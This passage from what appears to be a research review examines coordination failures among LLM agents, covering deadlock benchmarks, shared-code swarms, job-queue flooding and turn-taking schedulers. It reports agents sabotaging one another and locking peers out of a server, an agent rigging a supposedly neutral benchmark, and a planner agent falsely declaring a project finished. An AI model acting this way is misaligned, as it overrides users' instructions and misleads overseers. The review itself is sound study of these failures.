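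In the *reasoning about neighbours* condition, agents had to predict what each neighbour would do and then choose a move that avoided a conflict even if the neighbours reasoned alike. The agents avoided deadlock in 19 of 20 runs. This reasoning should not help identical agents, who would all predict a rush for the forks and all wait, so the agents' choices must have differed. The difference could have come from random sampling or from the seat numbers in the prompts, but the test does not show which. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that predicting the other agent's move helped when two agents had to pick different targets.

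The prompt with no stated goal omitted the instruction to coordinate and the accompanying explanation of deadlock. All 20 groups given this prompt deadlocked before eating any meals. Groups given the default prompt deadlocked almost as often, and the two intervals overlap, but some of them ate before deadlocking.

Memory had no detectable effect, even when the researchers combined a memory of three steps with one round of messages (80% deadlock). This is to be expected, because as long as all the agents have made the same moves, they have the same memories, so memory adds no difference between them. Memory can preserve a successful division of roles, as in Crawford and Haller's repeated games, but only once the group has found one.

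Doubling the number of agents from five to ten cut the deadlock rate from 90% to 10%. The rate fell from 76.7% to 16.7% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 13.3% to zero for random play. With three agents, random play deadlocked about 60% of the time. Deadlock requires every agent to hold the fork on the same side, so it becomes less likely as more agents have the chance to choose differently.

That arithmetic may not account for the whole drop. If all of Gemini's deadlocks happened in the first step, a rate of 90% with five independent agents would imply 81% with ten. Either many deadlocks formed later, after several near misses, or the agents behaved differently at the larger table. Adding agents made stalls less common here, whereas participation fell in Paliskara and colleagues' larger teams. Ten agents at this table have ten forks and can eat in several places at once, but a larger team with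 one job has more agents who can leave it to someone else.

### Messages before the move

Hasan and BusiReddyGari revised their conclusion about communication. In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, which covered GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1, they concluded that messages did not solve the problem and could even raise deadlock rates, because agents did not keep to their stated intentions. The June 2026 revision limits the negative finding to a single round of communication. With one round, Llama's deadlock rate rose from 76.7% to 93.3%, but the intervals overlap.

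The first version also said that models succeed when they take turns, but the revision's sequential results for Opus and Grok do not fit that claim.

The difference between one round and three seems large, but the prompts suggest that the two conditions differ in more than the number of rounds. In the one-round condition, each agent writes its message and picks its action in the same reply, so its neighbours can't read the message until they choose their next move. A group can therefore deadlock in the first step, before any agent has read a message. With three or five rounds, the agents exchange plans before any of them acts.

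Suppose all five philosophers announce that they will take the left fork. If the announcements arrive along with the moves, they come too late to prevent the deadlock. If they arrive earlier, philosopher 2 can see the problem and offer to wait, and its neighbours can plan around the offer in the next round. Hasan and BusiReddyGari did not test a single round of messages before the agents moved, so we don't know whether Gemini needed three rounds or only needed to talk first. Five rounds gave no further benefit, since one deadlock in 20 runs is statistically indistinguishable from none. Talking before moving also requires at least three replies from each agent for every move.

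One-word messages can be enough to coordinate agents when they all have to do the same thing. In a stag hunt, the players earn most if all of them hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone does badly. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that, in groups of four, one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7% when the agents all ran on different models, and from 52.2% to 100% when they came in two pairs from the same model family. Matching announcements don't solve the dining philosophers problem, because if all five philosophers pick up their left fork, none of them can get a second one.

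### Newer models at the table

In the best replication, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), the same researchers, Hasan and BusiReddyGari, tested newer models in a changed version of the game. The agents act one at a time, in an order shuffled every round. Eating is now a separate action, so a meal takes at least three turns. A run has only five rounds, so each philosopher can eat at most once. The prompt includes a warning that if everyone holds one fork, nobody eats.

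The table gives results for five philosophers over 30 runs per model. The last column converts the reported throughput into meals per run.

| Model | Deadlock (%) | Meals per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87 | 0.5 |

Taking turns does not solve the problem for every model. GPT-5.4 deadlocked in more than half its runs, although GPT-5.2 never did in the sequential mode of DPBench. Opus showed the opposite pattern, with deadlock rates of 60% for version 4.5 and 10% for version 4.7. The games differ too much to say whether either model line got better or worse, but model rankings from one version of the test evidently do not carry over to another.

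The shuffled order may make the task harder. An agent that sees a free fork on its left and a taken one on its right cannot tell whether it would be the second philosopher to take a fork or the last. Taking the fork causes a deadlock only if it is the last, because every philosopher then holds one fork and waits for another.

Mistral-Small 24B seldom deadlocked at this table but never ate, which shows why avoiding deadlock is a poor goal by itself. The researchers scored each run with one point for ending without deadlock, plus half the throughput, minus 0.3 times the variance in meals and 0.1 times the share of idle turns. Mistral averaged 0.827 on this scale, close to Opus 4.7's 0.866, and it had the highest scores at tables of ten and fifteen. For the four commercial models, meals slightly lowered the average score because the penalty for uneven shares outweighed the bonus for eating.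 In a side experiment, the program could not read any of a small DeepSeek model's replies as actions, so the model never picked up a fork and scored a perfect 1.0.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B on this score with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. After 16 training steps, its deadlock rate was 90%, up from 87%, and it ate even less. The change in score was well within what chance could produce. This was a single run using a score that hardly rewards eating, so it does not rule out that training could teach agents to share forks. An earlier version of the paper, *GRPO Does Not Close the Multi-Agent Coordination Gap* (2026), treated the score as a measure of coordination and contrasted Mistral's high scores with Qwen's low ones. The revision examines whether the score measures coordination at all.

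The benefit of a larger table seems to hold for GPT-5.4, whose average score rose from 0.454 with five philosophers to 0.965 with fifteen. Since meals can add at most 0.1, its deadlock rate with fifteen must have been below 14%. Qwen3-14B gained much less, and its score of 0.35 with ten philosophers implies that it still deadlocked in roughly half its runs or more.

### Protocol or ability

In the revised DPBench paper, Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that whether a model coordinates or deadlocks depends on the protocol, not on the model's capability. By protocol they mean the rules of the simulation, including when agents act and talk and what instructions they get. The Gemini results support only the claim about protocol. The same model's deadlock rate fell from 90% to zero when the protocol changed, a drop too large to be due to chance even with only 20 or 30 runs per condition.

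But these experiments do not vary the model, so they cannot show that the choice of model is unimportant. Comparisons that do vary it suggest that it matters. Under the same simultaneous protocol, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini in 90%, and their intervals are far apart. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's later test, rates under one protocol ranged from 10% to 87%. It is less clear which quality of the models produces these differences. General ability is unlikely to explain them, since GPT-5.4 deadlocked five times as often as Grok 4.2, and random players deadlocked less than any model in the simultaneous mode. A habit such as always grabbing the left fork, or always waiting when in doubt, would fit the results better.

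Other contention tests also suggest that capable agents can crowd the same resource when they reason alike. In the El Farol bar problem, agents decide independently whether to go to a bar with limited room, and going is worthwhile only if enough others stay away. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that language-model agents coordinated no better in such a setting than people or simple baselines. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents built on the same model interpreted a shared forecast the same way and avoided the emptier road, which people were willing to use. Neither case is a deadlock, since each agent can choose again, but copies of a model still waste capacity by making the same choice.

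For a designer, the parity rule and early messages are still the most promising remedies from these tests, but they have been shown to work only on one model from 2025. The obvious next experiment is to test both remedies on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-14B, which deadlocked most in the newer game, and to count each agent's meals as well as deadlocks.

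## Collisions over shared code and computing time

At the dining table, each agent chooses among four actions. In open-ended work, agents also choose what to work on, what to name it and which files to change, so copies of a model have far more ways to differ. In the experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), they still often made the same choice.

### The same first idea

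Anthropic started 30 agents at the same moment, all running on the same model, and asked them to build a game. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of changes in a code repository) named "mvp-game-loop". "MVP" means the simplest version of a product that works, and a game loop is the cycle that reads the player's input and updates the game. Two agents picked at random from the 30 had at least a 35% chance of having chosen the same name, even though they could have used almost any name.

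A program can prevent name clashes by adding each agent's number to the name. The larger problem is that the 18 agents had probably all decided to start with the same piece of the game. Yuan and colleagues' limit for two agents drawing from one distribution assumes that every option is equally likely, which is the best case. Agents do much worse when their model strongly favours one option, however many options it has.

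Anthropic asked another group of agents to each create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating the paths of light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. The agents could message one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Agents can crowd computing resources in the same way. In another experiment, they had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million job requests.

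Each agent had a reason to ask often, because the one that asked most often was the most likely to be asking when a slot opened. But once they all did this, none had an advantage. If every agent had asked once a minute, their relative chances would have been the same with 1,800 times fewer requests. Anthropic does not give the system's capacity, so it is unclear how many more jobs could have run without the extra requests.

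Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' prompts, their motivations and the model's tendency to collaborate. A first-come, first-served queue would depend less on these factors. Each agent would submit a job once and get a place in line, and asking again would not move the job forward.

### Eighty agents, one game

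Agents can share a project with little trouble when they don't need one another's results. Anthropic had 45 agents with identical prompts search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and discuss their findings on a forum. In a search like this, an agent that misses a flaw does not hold up the others. The agents found 266 flaws, and some agents specialised in particular types.

In its main test of agents on work whose parts depend heavily on one another, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. They proposed code changes through pull requests.

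Anthropic measured coordination in two ways. The *merged fraction* is the share of pull requests that agents had merged by the end of the run. *Code sharing* measures how much an agent works on files that others also write. It is the average proportion of each file that other agents wrote, with more weight given to files where the agent wrote a larger share.

Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and other agents wrote the rest. Its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. An agent that wrote a fifth of each of five files scores 0.8. Anthropic reports the score of the median agent in each run.

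The fraction of pull requests that were merged fell as groups grew, most steeply for the two oldest models. In groups of 80, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those on Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed few of them. The agents worked on the same files, made conflicting changes, and abandoned them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but the median agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Changes to different files rarely conflict, so a group can merge a larger fraction of its pull requests if its agents work in separate files. For example, one agent might write a shop and another an inventory, and both changes would merge, but players could not buy anything unless one of the agents also edited the code that connects the two.

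Low code sharing can result from good planning, which gives each programmer separate files, or from agents ignoring one another, and the score does not distinguish between the two. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merged fraction with relatively high code sharing, which is better evidence of cooperation.

Even that did not produce a good game. Whichever model wrote them, the games did not run at human speed, had confusing interfaces and were very hard to learn. Prompts that assigned team types or appointed one agent as CEO made little difference, whereas team leads clearly helped Paliskara and colleagues' agents share a computing budget. A merged pull request is not evidence that the project needed the change.

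### Three agents with incompatible goals

The agents building a game shared a goal, but Anthropic also gave three copies of a model incompatible instructions, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Each copy had to rewrite the same Python server program in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none knew about the others. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work.

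Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and sorted the outcomes into four kinds:

- *Force*: an agent ends the conflict by locking others out of the server.
- *Passivity*: all but one of the agents refuse to take any further part.
- *Truce*: all the agents agree on a way to end the conflict.
- *No settlement*: the conflict is still going on when time runs out.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, though in some episodes, as in some with Mythos Preview, an agent first locked the others out and later reversed the lockout. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

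An unsettled conflict of this kind can become a livelock. Suppose the Rust agent installs its version of the program. The TypeScript agent finds its version gone and restores it, the Go agent replaces that one, and the Rust agent reinstalls its own. Every installation succeeds, but the server keeps returning to an earlier state. No agent is waiting for another, so a wait-for graph would have no arrows. One Mythos Preview agent recognised the danger and wrote of an "infinite deploy war". Some agents also wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs, and such a script can continue the conflict while the agent that wrote it does something else.

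The three goals conflicted, so no outcome could satisfy all the instructions. But all three users presumably wanted a working server, and the group made no progress towards one while its members undid one another's changes.

A livelock between two agents ends as soon as one gives up, because nobody then undoes the other's work. With three agents, two have to give up. The server ends up in the most persistent agent's language, which may not be the one its owners need. The other two users do not get what they asked for, and nobody has resolved the contradiction between the instructions.

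A truce can also leave the original question unanswered. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the other two accepted defeat. Their users had not agreed to decide the matter by contest. Other groups explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene, so that someone with the authority to choose a language could do so.

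### Ways to claim work

Agents with compatible goals still need to know which tasks other agents have already taken. Databases and operating systems have long used several methods for this, and two engineering reports from early 2026 describe how language-model agents handled some of them. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, ran hundreds of agents simultaneously on a single codebase. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project in which 16 agents running on Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run.

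Neither is a controlled experiment. Lin's team changed models, prompts and team structure along the way, and Carlini does not compare his team with one that lacked a claiming system. Both authors also work for companies that sell the technology they tested.

A **lock** lets only one agent at a time change a file or task. An agent requests the lock by naming the file or task, and the program grants the request if the lock is free. Any other agent that wants the lock must wait until the holder releases it. An agent that needs several locks should take them in a fixed order, as the dining philosophers do with numbered forks.

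In Cursor's first design, agents of equal rank used a shared file to see what the others were doing, claim tasks and update their status. A lock protected the file, but agents kept it too long or did not release it. Some failed while holding the lock, tried to take it when they already had it, or edited the file without it. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that more prompting did not help.

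Even when the lock worked, 20 agents got only about as much done as two or three would have without waiting; Lin's later report gives a range of one to three. For example, if each agent needs the lock for a third of its working time, three agents can keep it in constant use, and a fourth adds nothing. Ordinary software may hold such a lock for a fraction of a second, but an agent that takes and releases it in separate steps holds it for at least as long as the model takes to produce its next reply.

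A **lease** is a lock that expires. An agent requests a task for a set length of time, and the program frees the task when that time is up unless the agent renews the lease. An agent that crashes or fails to release its task therefore cannot block the others forever. In Coffman and colleagues' terms, a lease removes the "no preemption" condition, because the program can take the task back before the agent has finished.

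Leases fail when an agent is slow but still working. Suppose an agent takes a 30-minute lease on a job that needs 40 minutes. After 30 minutes, the program gives the job to a second agent, and ten minutes later the first one submits its work without knowing it has lost the claim. To prevent this, the program can number the leases and reject work submitted under an old number.

Lin and Carlini do not report using leases. Carlini found that Claude cannot tell time and will spend hours running tests if left alone, so an agent may not renew its lease on schedule. The program could renew the lease automatically while the agent is active, but an agent stuck in a loop would then keep its task indefinitely.

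On a *task board* with *atomic claims*, an agent submits its name and the task it wants. The program checks that the task is free and marks it as taken in one indivisible step. If two agents ask for the same task at once, one gets it and the other is refused. Agents can't forget to unlock the board, because the program does the locking.

Carlini built a simple system for claiming tasks out of text files. An agent claims a task by adding a file such as "parse_if_statement.txt" to a shared folder, and deletes the file when it finishes. If two agents claim the same task, Git, the version control system that stores the code, accepts the first claim and rejects the second until that agent downloads the latest files. Those files include the first agent's claim, so the second agent has to pick another task. Each claim should contain the agent's name, because Git reports no conflict between identical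 files and copies of a model could easily write the same text.

A claim can still remain after the agent that made it has stopped. One of Carlini's agents accidentally shut down the loop that was running it. If that agent had a claim at the time, the claim file would have stayed in the folder until someone removed it. A task board also cannot detect that two tasks with different names involve the same work, or make agents choose difficult tasks.

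**Separate working copies.** Two agents with different tasks may still need to edit the same file. To avoid disrupting each other with unfinished work, each agent can edit its own full copy of the code and submit the result to be merged. Their changes can still conflict at the merge.

The reports differ on how well agents handle such conflicts. Carlini writes that they were frequent but that Claude could resolve them, and Lin's first report also describes workers as capable of this. In the later *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin writes that workers are bad at it and in practice either overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Changes were far more frequent in that later work, which may account for some of the difference.

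Opus 4.6 did much better in Carlini's project than in Anthropic's game runs, where it left most pull requests unmerged. Carlini's team was smaller than the largest game groups and had extensive tests to work against. Each agent also merged its own work as part of finishing a task, so completed changes did not pile up unmerged. It is impossible to say which of these differences helped, but the results show that a model that does poorly in one arrangement can do better in another.

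Lin's team tried two ways of using a separate agent to help with merging. In the first, all work had to pass through an integrator agent, which became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. In the later system, a neutral agent steps in only when two changes conflict.

Under *optimistic writing*, an agent changes shared state without reserving it first. The agent reads the current state and its version number, prepares a change, and submits the change with that number. The program accepts the change if the version is still current. Otherwise it rejects the change as stale, and the agent has to read the new state and try again.

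No agent can block the others by forgetting to release a lock, but agents waste work when many submit at once. If 20 agents read the same version and submit changes together, one succeeds and 19 fail. If those that fail keep retrying together, the group needs 210 attempts to make 20 changes. One agent succeeds in every round, so the group keeps making progress, but an agent with a long job may repeatedly lose to quicker ones. A version check that covers only one file can also miss conflicts between files. For example, one agent may rename a function while another adds a call to the old name in another file.

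Cursor replaced the lock on its coordination file with optimistic concurrency control. Lin found this simpler and more robust, but the agents were still confused about how to coordinate.

### Hard tasks and shared bugs

Cursor's flat teams had another problem that reliable claims did not solve. With no agent in charge, every agent avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and work went on for long periods without progress. Each agent appeared busy but left the hard problems to the others, which is deferral. A task board would record these problems as unclaimed, but an agent would still have to take them on.

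Cursor therefore separated planners from workers. Planners divide the goal into tasks and may appoint sub-planners for parts of it. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code and reports back to the planner that requested it. Hundreds of agents organized this way spent about a week working on a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. According to Lin, the agents had few conflicts although they all submitted changes to the same branch.

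The division of roles took several attempts. In one version, a single agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code and merged the results. It slept at random, did the workers' jobs itself and said the project was finished when it was not. Lin concluded that the agent had too many roles. In the final design, the main planner writes no code.

Strict quality rules could also stall the group. When every change had to leave the whole project free of errors, one typo held up everyone. Many agents then left their own tasks to fix it and interfered with one another's work. Cursor instead allowed a small, steady number of errors, and recommends a separate clean-up before release.

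Carlini's team hit the same problem with a larger task. The 16 agents worked well while they had hundreds of separate tests to pass, since each could choose a different one. They then tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which was in effect one giant test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. If one agent had claimed the bug, the others would not have overwritten its fix, but those 15 would have had nothing useful to do until it finished.

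Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Different agents then found different bugs in different files. Later they also had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

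The new test broke the symmetry between the agents by having a program make the random choice. It also turned one task into many, which no method of claiming tasks can do.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, although it relied on GCC for one step on one of them. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, reviewed the code and compared it to "a competent textbook implementation" (quoted in Willison, *The Claude C Compiler*). The agents clearly made progress, but there was no comparison run to show how much faster 16 agents were than one.

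Lin's team at Cursor later compared its old and new systems by having each rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual, with the same models and time limit. With Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits (saved sets of changes) and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts before the team paused it after about two hours. One file, which 1,173 agents had worked on, accounted for 7,771 of the conflicts. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of the tests.

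Most of that drop in conflicts came from making fewer commits. The old system committed about 70 times as fast as the new one, which means the new one made only about 1,000 commits in its first two hours. If it kept up that pace, it had at most one conflict for every two commits, compared with about one per commit in the old system. The new system combined a neutral merge agent with shared design documents, limits on oversized files, extra reviews and other changes. Lin's team did not test these separately, so it is unclear which of them reduced the conflicts.

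## How turn order and message delivery cause or prevent stalls

The coding agents in the last section collided less when a program recorded who had claimed which task. A simulation can also prevent collisions through its scheduler, which decides when each agent acts and what it has read by then. The scheduler affects which stalls can occur and whether the group gets another chance after one.

### Fixed turns and simultaneous rounds

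In a *fixed rotation*, agents act one at a time in a set order. *Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) describes an early system that used GPT-4 to simulate bargaining, bail hearings and auctions. Fixed rotation was one of its six protocols. Another picked speakers at random, and in two more, a central agent, such as a judge, alternated with the others. The system used GPT-4 to judge which protocol suited each scenario.

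A rotation breaks the symmetry between agents by giving each a different place in the order. In the town hall, the baker can take the key before the teacher and the carpenter choose their moves, so the three don't all reach for it at once. The group still stalls if every agent passes.

A limit on total turns leaves larger groups with fewer chances to recover. Manning and colleagues allowed twenty statements per conversation, which gives three agents six or seven each but ten agents only two each. If one agent speaks after each turn by any other agent, it makes half the statements, so the group depends heavily on what that agent says.

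In *simultaneous rounds*, agents choose without seeing one another's current moves. This suits a sealed-bid auction but does not break the symmetry between identical agents, because a rule such as "the lowest number wins" separates them only after they have committed to their moves. They may all wait, all reach for the key, or each take one fork.

### A model that picks the speaker

Under *speaker selection*, a separate model reads the transcript and chooses which agent speaks next. This was the fifth protocol in Manning and colleagues' system. In the sixth, every agent first wrote a private reply, and the selecting model made one of them public. If two agents in the hall replied "wait" and one replied "take the key", the selector could choose the useful reply, but it would have no useful option if all three replied "wait".

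A selector can break symmetry in any way its prompt allows, but it can also prolong a discussion loop. If the baker and the teacher are thanking each other, a selector reading the transcript is likely to pick one of them to speak next, and the carpenter may never get a turn. A selector can also name an agent that does not exist. Concordia's release notes list a fix for this kind of error in the sequential engine, where the game master can choose who acts (Google DeepMind, 2026).

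A simulation also needs a way to decide when a conversation ends. After every statement, Manning and colleagues' system showed the transcript to an outside model and asked whether the conversation should continue. They compared this to the halting problem, the problem of telling whether any given program will finish, which Alan Turing proved no general method can solve. The comparison is loose, because the limit of twenty statements ends every conversation anyway, and the difficulty is in choosing a good moment to stop.

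In the hall, the outside model might treat "The carpenter will open the door" as a natural ending and stop the run before the carpenter's next turn. Google DeepMind found that some models were more likely than others to end Concordia simulations early, and added an option to prevent this in conversations. With that option on, a group that has finished may keep talking until the step limit.

### Agents that bid for the floor

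Agents can also decide for themselves whether to ask for a turn. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Before-Speak*, simulated town hall debates about a rule requiring solar panels. In each interval, their program takes three steps:

1. It asks every agent to update its private view of the discussion, decide whether it wants to speak, and estimate how many seconds it needs to respond.
2. It gives the floor to the willing agent with the lowest estimate.
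3. It sends that agent's statement to everyone.

The estimates break the symmetry only if they differ, so copies of a model that give the same estimate need another tie-break. Rewarding speed may also favour talk over action, because saying "Someone should open the door" takes less thought than planning how to open it.

Yang and colleagues tested two rules for intervals in which no agent wants to speak. One, called Force Speak, has the program pick an agent at random and require it to make a statement, while the other lets every agent stay silent. Silence is a legitimate result in a study of public opinion, but it can be a stall when the agents have a task to complete together.

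Two of the agents' ratings predicted whether they wanted to speak: how strongly the discussion conflicted with their own position, and how much social pressure they perceived to keep quiet. On scales from 0 to 1, an increase of 0.1 in conflict multiplied the odds of wanting to speak by about 4.3, and the same increase in pressure multiplied them by about 0.24. With both ratings at their average, the odds were about one-sixth as high when agents had to volunteer as when they spoke in rotation.

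The agents in the hall could have this problem because they all agree that someone should open the door, so they have little conflict to prompt them to speak. But Yang and colleagues used personas with opinions to defend, mostly ran them on the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and did not measure progress on a task. We therefore can't estimate from their results how often a working team would fall silent.

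The program can also calculate the bids itself. *FORMS*, the system in *Shaping Opinion* (2026), scores each agent, partly on whether someone has addressed it directly, and lets the highest-scoring eligible agent speak. It also has a rule to stop one agent from monopolising the conversation. If such a rule excluded only the last speaker, two agents could still alternate indefinitely while a third waited.

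### Event queues and silence

With an *event queue*, an agent acts only when an event, usually a message, wakes it. When it stops working, any messages it sent become new events. Agents differ in what they receive and when. In the personal-assistant environment of Paliskara and colleagues, each agent starts with a message from its user, and after that only a direct message from another agent can wake it. The run ends early if no agent is working and no message is waiting.

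Under the same rules, the town hall run could go as follows:

1. The program wakes all three agents and tells them that the meeting starts at six and the key is beside the door.
2. The baker writes to the carpenter, "Can you open up, or shall I?", and stops.
3. The teacher and the carpenter send nothing and stop, each expecting a message when the door is open.
4. The baker's message wakes the carpenter, who replies, "Either is fine. Let me know."
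5. The reply wakes the baker, who sees no question to answer and stops.
6. No agent is working and no message is waiting, so the program ends the run with the door still locked.

This stall begins as deferral, because each agent could have taken the key while it was awake. Once all three are asleep, they are deadlocked, because only a message from another agent can wake them. If the agents took turns in a rotation, all three would get another chance in the next round.

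A timer can prevent this. For example, the program could wake the baker at a quarter to six if the door is still locked. In Paliskara and colleagues' computing-budget environment, the program first wakes agents that have unread messages. If there are none, it wakes the next agent in a fixed order. The clinic works similarly, but its program wakes the agent whose caller has waited longest before it uses the fixed order. In both, an agent can get a turn even if nobody writes to it.

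In these two environments, however, all agents share one simulated clock, so when one waits, time passes for the others too. An agent managing the computing budget can wait up to 60 minutes with a single command. If sixteen agents each did this in turn, sixteen hours would pass before the first acted again, longer than the 15 hours a job normally needs. This may explain some of the low participation in larger teams.

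Concordia gained an engine for fully asynchronous simulations in March 2026. The United Nations University offers a web form for building Concordia simulations that lets users set how often each agent acts on a simulated social network. A rate of up to 1 is treated as a probability, so the program makes the random draw, which language models do badly. With three agents, each with a rate of one third, exactly one would act in 44% of draws and none in 30%. A silence would usually end within a few draws if the agents chosen did something useful.

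### Measured effects of turn order

Few experiments have measured how turn order affects progress. The most direct evidence comes from DPBench, where three of the five models no longer deadlocked when agents acted one at a time. Other studies have measured what an agent gains by speaking first.

*When Order Matters* (2026) put one strong model and two weaker ones in a debate where they spoke in turn. When the strong model spoke last instead of first, its influence on the majority answer was 21 percentage points lower and the group's answers were less accurate. In the debates in *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), the agent that spoke first won more often than chance, whichever side it argued.

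These results suggest letting the best-informed agent speak first, if the designer knows which one that is. An influential first proposal could also help a group that needs to agree on any workable plan, such as who takes the key. Both studies measured who shaped or won an argument, so neither tested this.

In *CalBench* (2026), where agents arrange meetings, going first affected the agents' privacy but made no clear difference to the quality of their schedules. The first speaker often steered the negotiation by proposing times or ruling them out before it had seen how much the others would reveal. The cost of its meetings above the best possible schedule averaged 1.84, compared with 1.86 for later speakers, which was not a statistically significant difference. Because the test compared agents by their place in the order, it cannot show whether a different order would have given the whole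 group a better schedule or a quicker agreement.

### Acting on old information

When agents act at the same time, each chooses its move from a description of the world that may already be out of date. Suppose a baker and a teacher both see a locked door and both turn the key. The baker unlocks the door and the teacher locks it again. Both then see a locked door and repeat the mistake. The designer could prevent this livelock by replacing "turn the key" with "make sure the door is unlocked", which leaves the door unlocked even if both agents do it.

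Conversation has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues point out that agents writing in parallel have read the earlier rounds but not each other's current messages, so they may repeat or fail to answer one another's points.

In the personal-assistant environment, all agents work at the same time. They arrange shared meals or trips for groups of 4, 8 or 16 users, one of whom has a special request. In one scenario, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. Darius, who has coeliac disease, asks the others not to spend the budget on certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two gluten-free sides are enough. An order that respects his wishes costs $91.90.

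In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that went against the special request, such as removing a dish the user wanted. One Sonnet 5 run contained 519 such edits, or about one every two and a half seconds over the 21 minutes allowed, which suggests a livelock in which agents kept reversing one another's changes. About 97% of the time, when Claude agents made such an edit to another user's items, they had not yet received any message from that user's agent.

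### Placing the order too early

The same environment also produced the opposite of a stall, in which an agent acted before reading information it needed. Only the agent that created the food cart could place the order. That agent received new messages only after its current turn ended, and a turn lasted until the agent stopped. It could therefore fill the cart and check out in one turn before receiving a message already sent about Darius's request.

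Long turns make coordination stalls more likely. Vezhnevets and colleagues designed Concordia's actors to return exactly one action per step, so the program can deliver new information between actions, such as after an agent fills a shopping cart but before it pays.

Paliskara and colleagues examined the runs that ended in an order or booking. In 94% to 99% of them, the agent that checked out either belonged to the user who made the special request or had been sent the request by another agent. But the request was in that agent's context at checkout in only 47% to 67% of these runs. Teams honoured the request in 56% to 68% of runs when it was in context and in 19% to 36% when it was not. This comparison alone does not establish how much having the request in context helped.

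Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers reran failed runs by Claude teams, adding a check that blocked checkout while the agent had unread messages. With the check, teams honoured the request in 73.1% of reruns for Opus 5 and 62.3% for Sonnet 5. Reruns without any change succeeded in 45.5% and 30.3% of cases, so part of the recovery came from trying again.

These percentages include only reruns that ended in an order or booking. If the check had caused some teams to wait until time ran out, those failures would be missing from the results. But too few reruns were missing to explain the improvement. Even if all had failed, the success rates with the check would have been at least 61% for Opus 5 and about 55% for Sonnet 5.

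The check may have helped in more than one way. In one version of the analysis, gains of 10 percentage points for Opus 5 and 17 for Sonnet 5 remained after adjusting for whether the request was in context at checkout. The delay may also have given other agents time to correct the order.

### Forcing agents to wait or to act

The table shows how often teams in the original experiment completed an order or booking, and how often the agent that placed it had the request in context. The last two rows come from a separate experiment in which Claude agents also had house rules in their prompts.

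| Model | Completed an order or booking (%) | Request in context at checkout (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 85.6 | 67.1 |
| Opus 5 | 87.1 | 65.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 95.5 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 97.6 | 52.5 |
| Opus 5 with house rules | 96.5 | 72.0 |
| Sonnet 5 with house rules | 95.9 | 76.7 |

Without house rules, the two models that completed the most orders also most often placed them without the request in context. Four models are too few to establish a general trade-off, and the results with house rules suggest that it can be avoided. For food orders, the rules made the agent that opened the cart responsible for checkout and told it to wait until everyone had something in the cart. With the rules, Opus 5 teams completed more orders and more often had the request in context.

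The rules alone raised the share of requests honoured from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. With coordinators, the share reached 88% and 75%, respectively. Even with the rules, agents still changed other users' items before hearing from those users' agents.

The unread-message check is unlikely to cause a deadlock because the agent that wants to check out can satisfy it without help, either by looking up the messages or by ending its turn so that they arrive. The agent remains blocked only if new messages keep coming.

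Paliskara and colleagues also tested a stricter system that added notes to the order and required every agent with items in it to approve its own part. Any change to that part cancelled the approval. This raised recovery to 78.9% for Opus 5 and 72.0% for Sonnet 5, but the confidence intervals overlapped with those for the simpler check. The approvals can also cause new stalls, because one sleeping agent can hold up the whole order and agents that keep adjusting the order can keep cancelling approvals.

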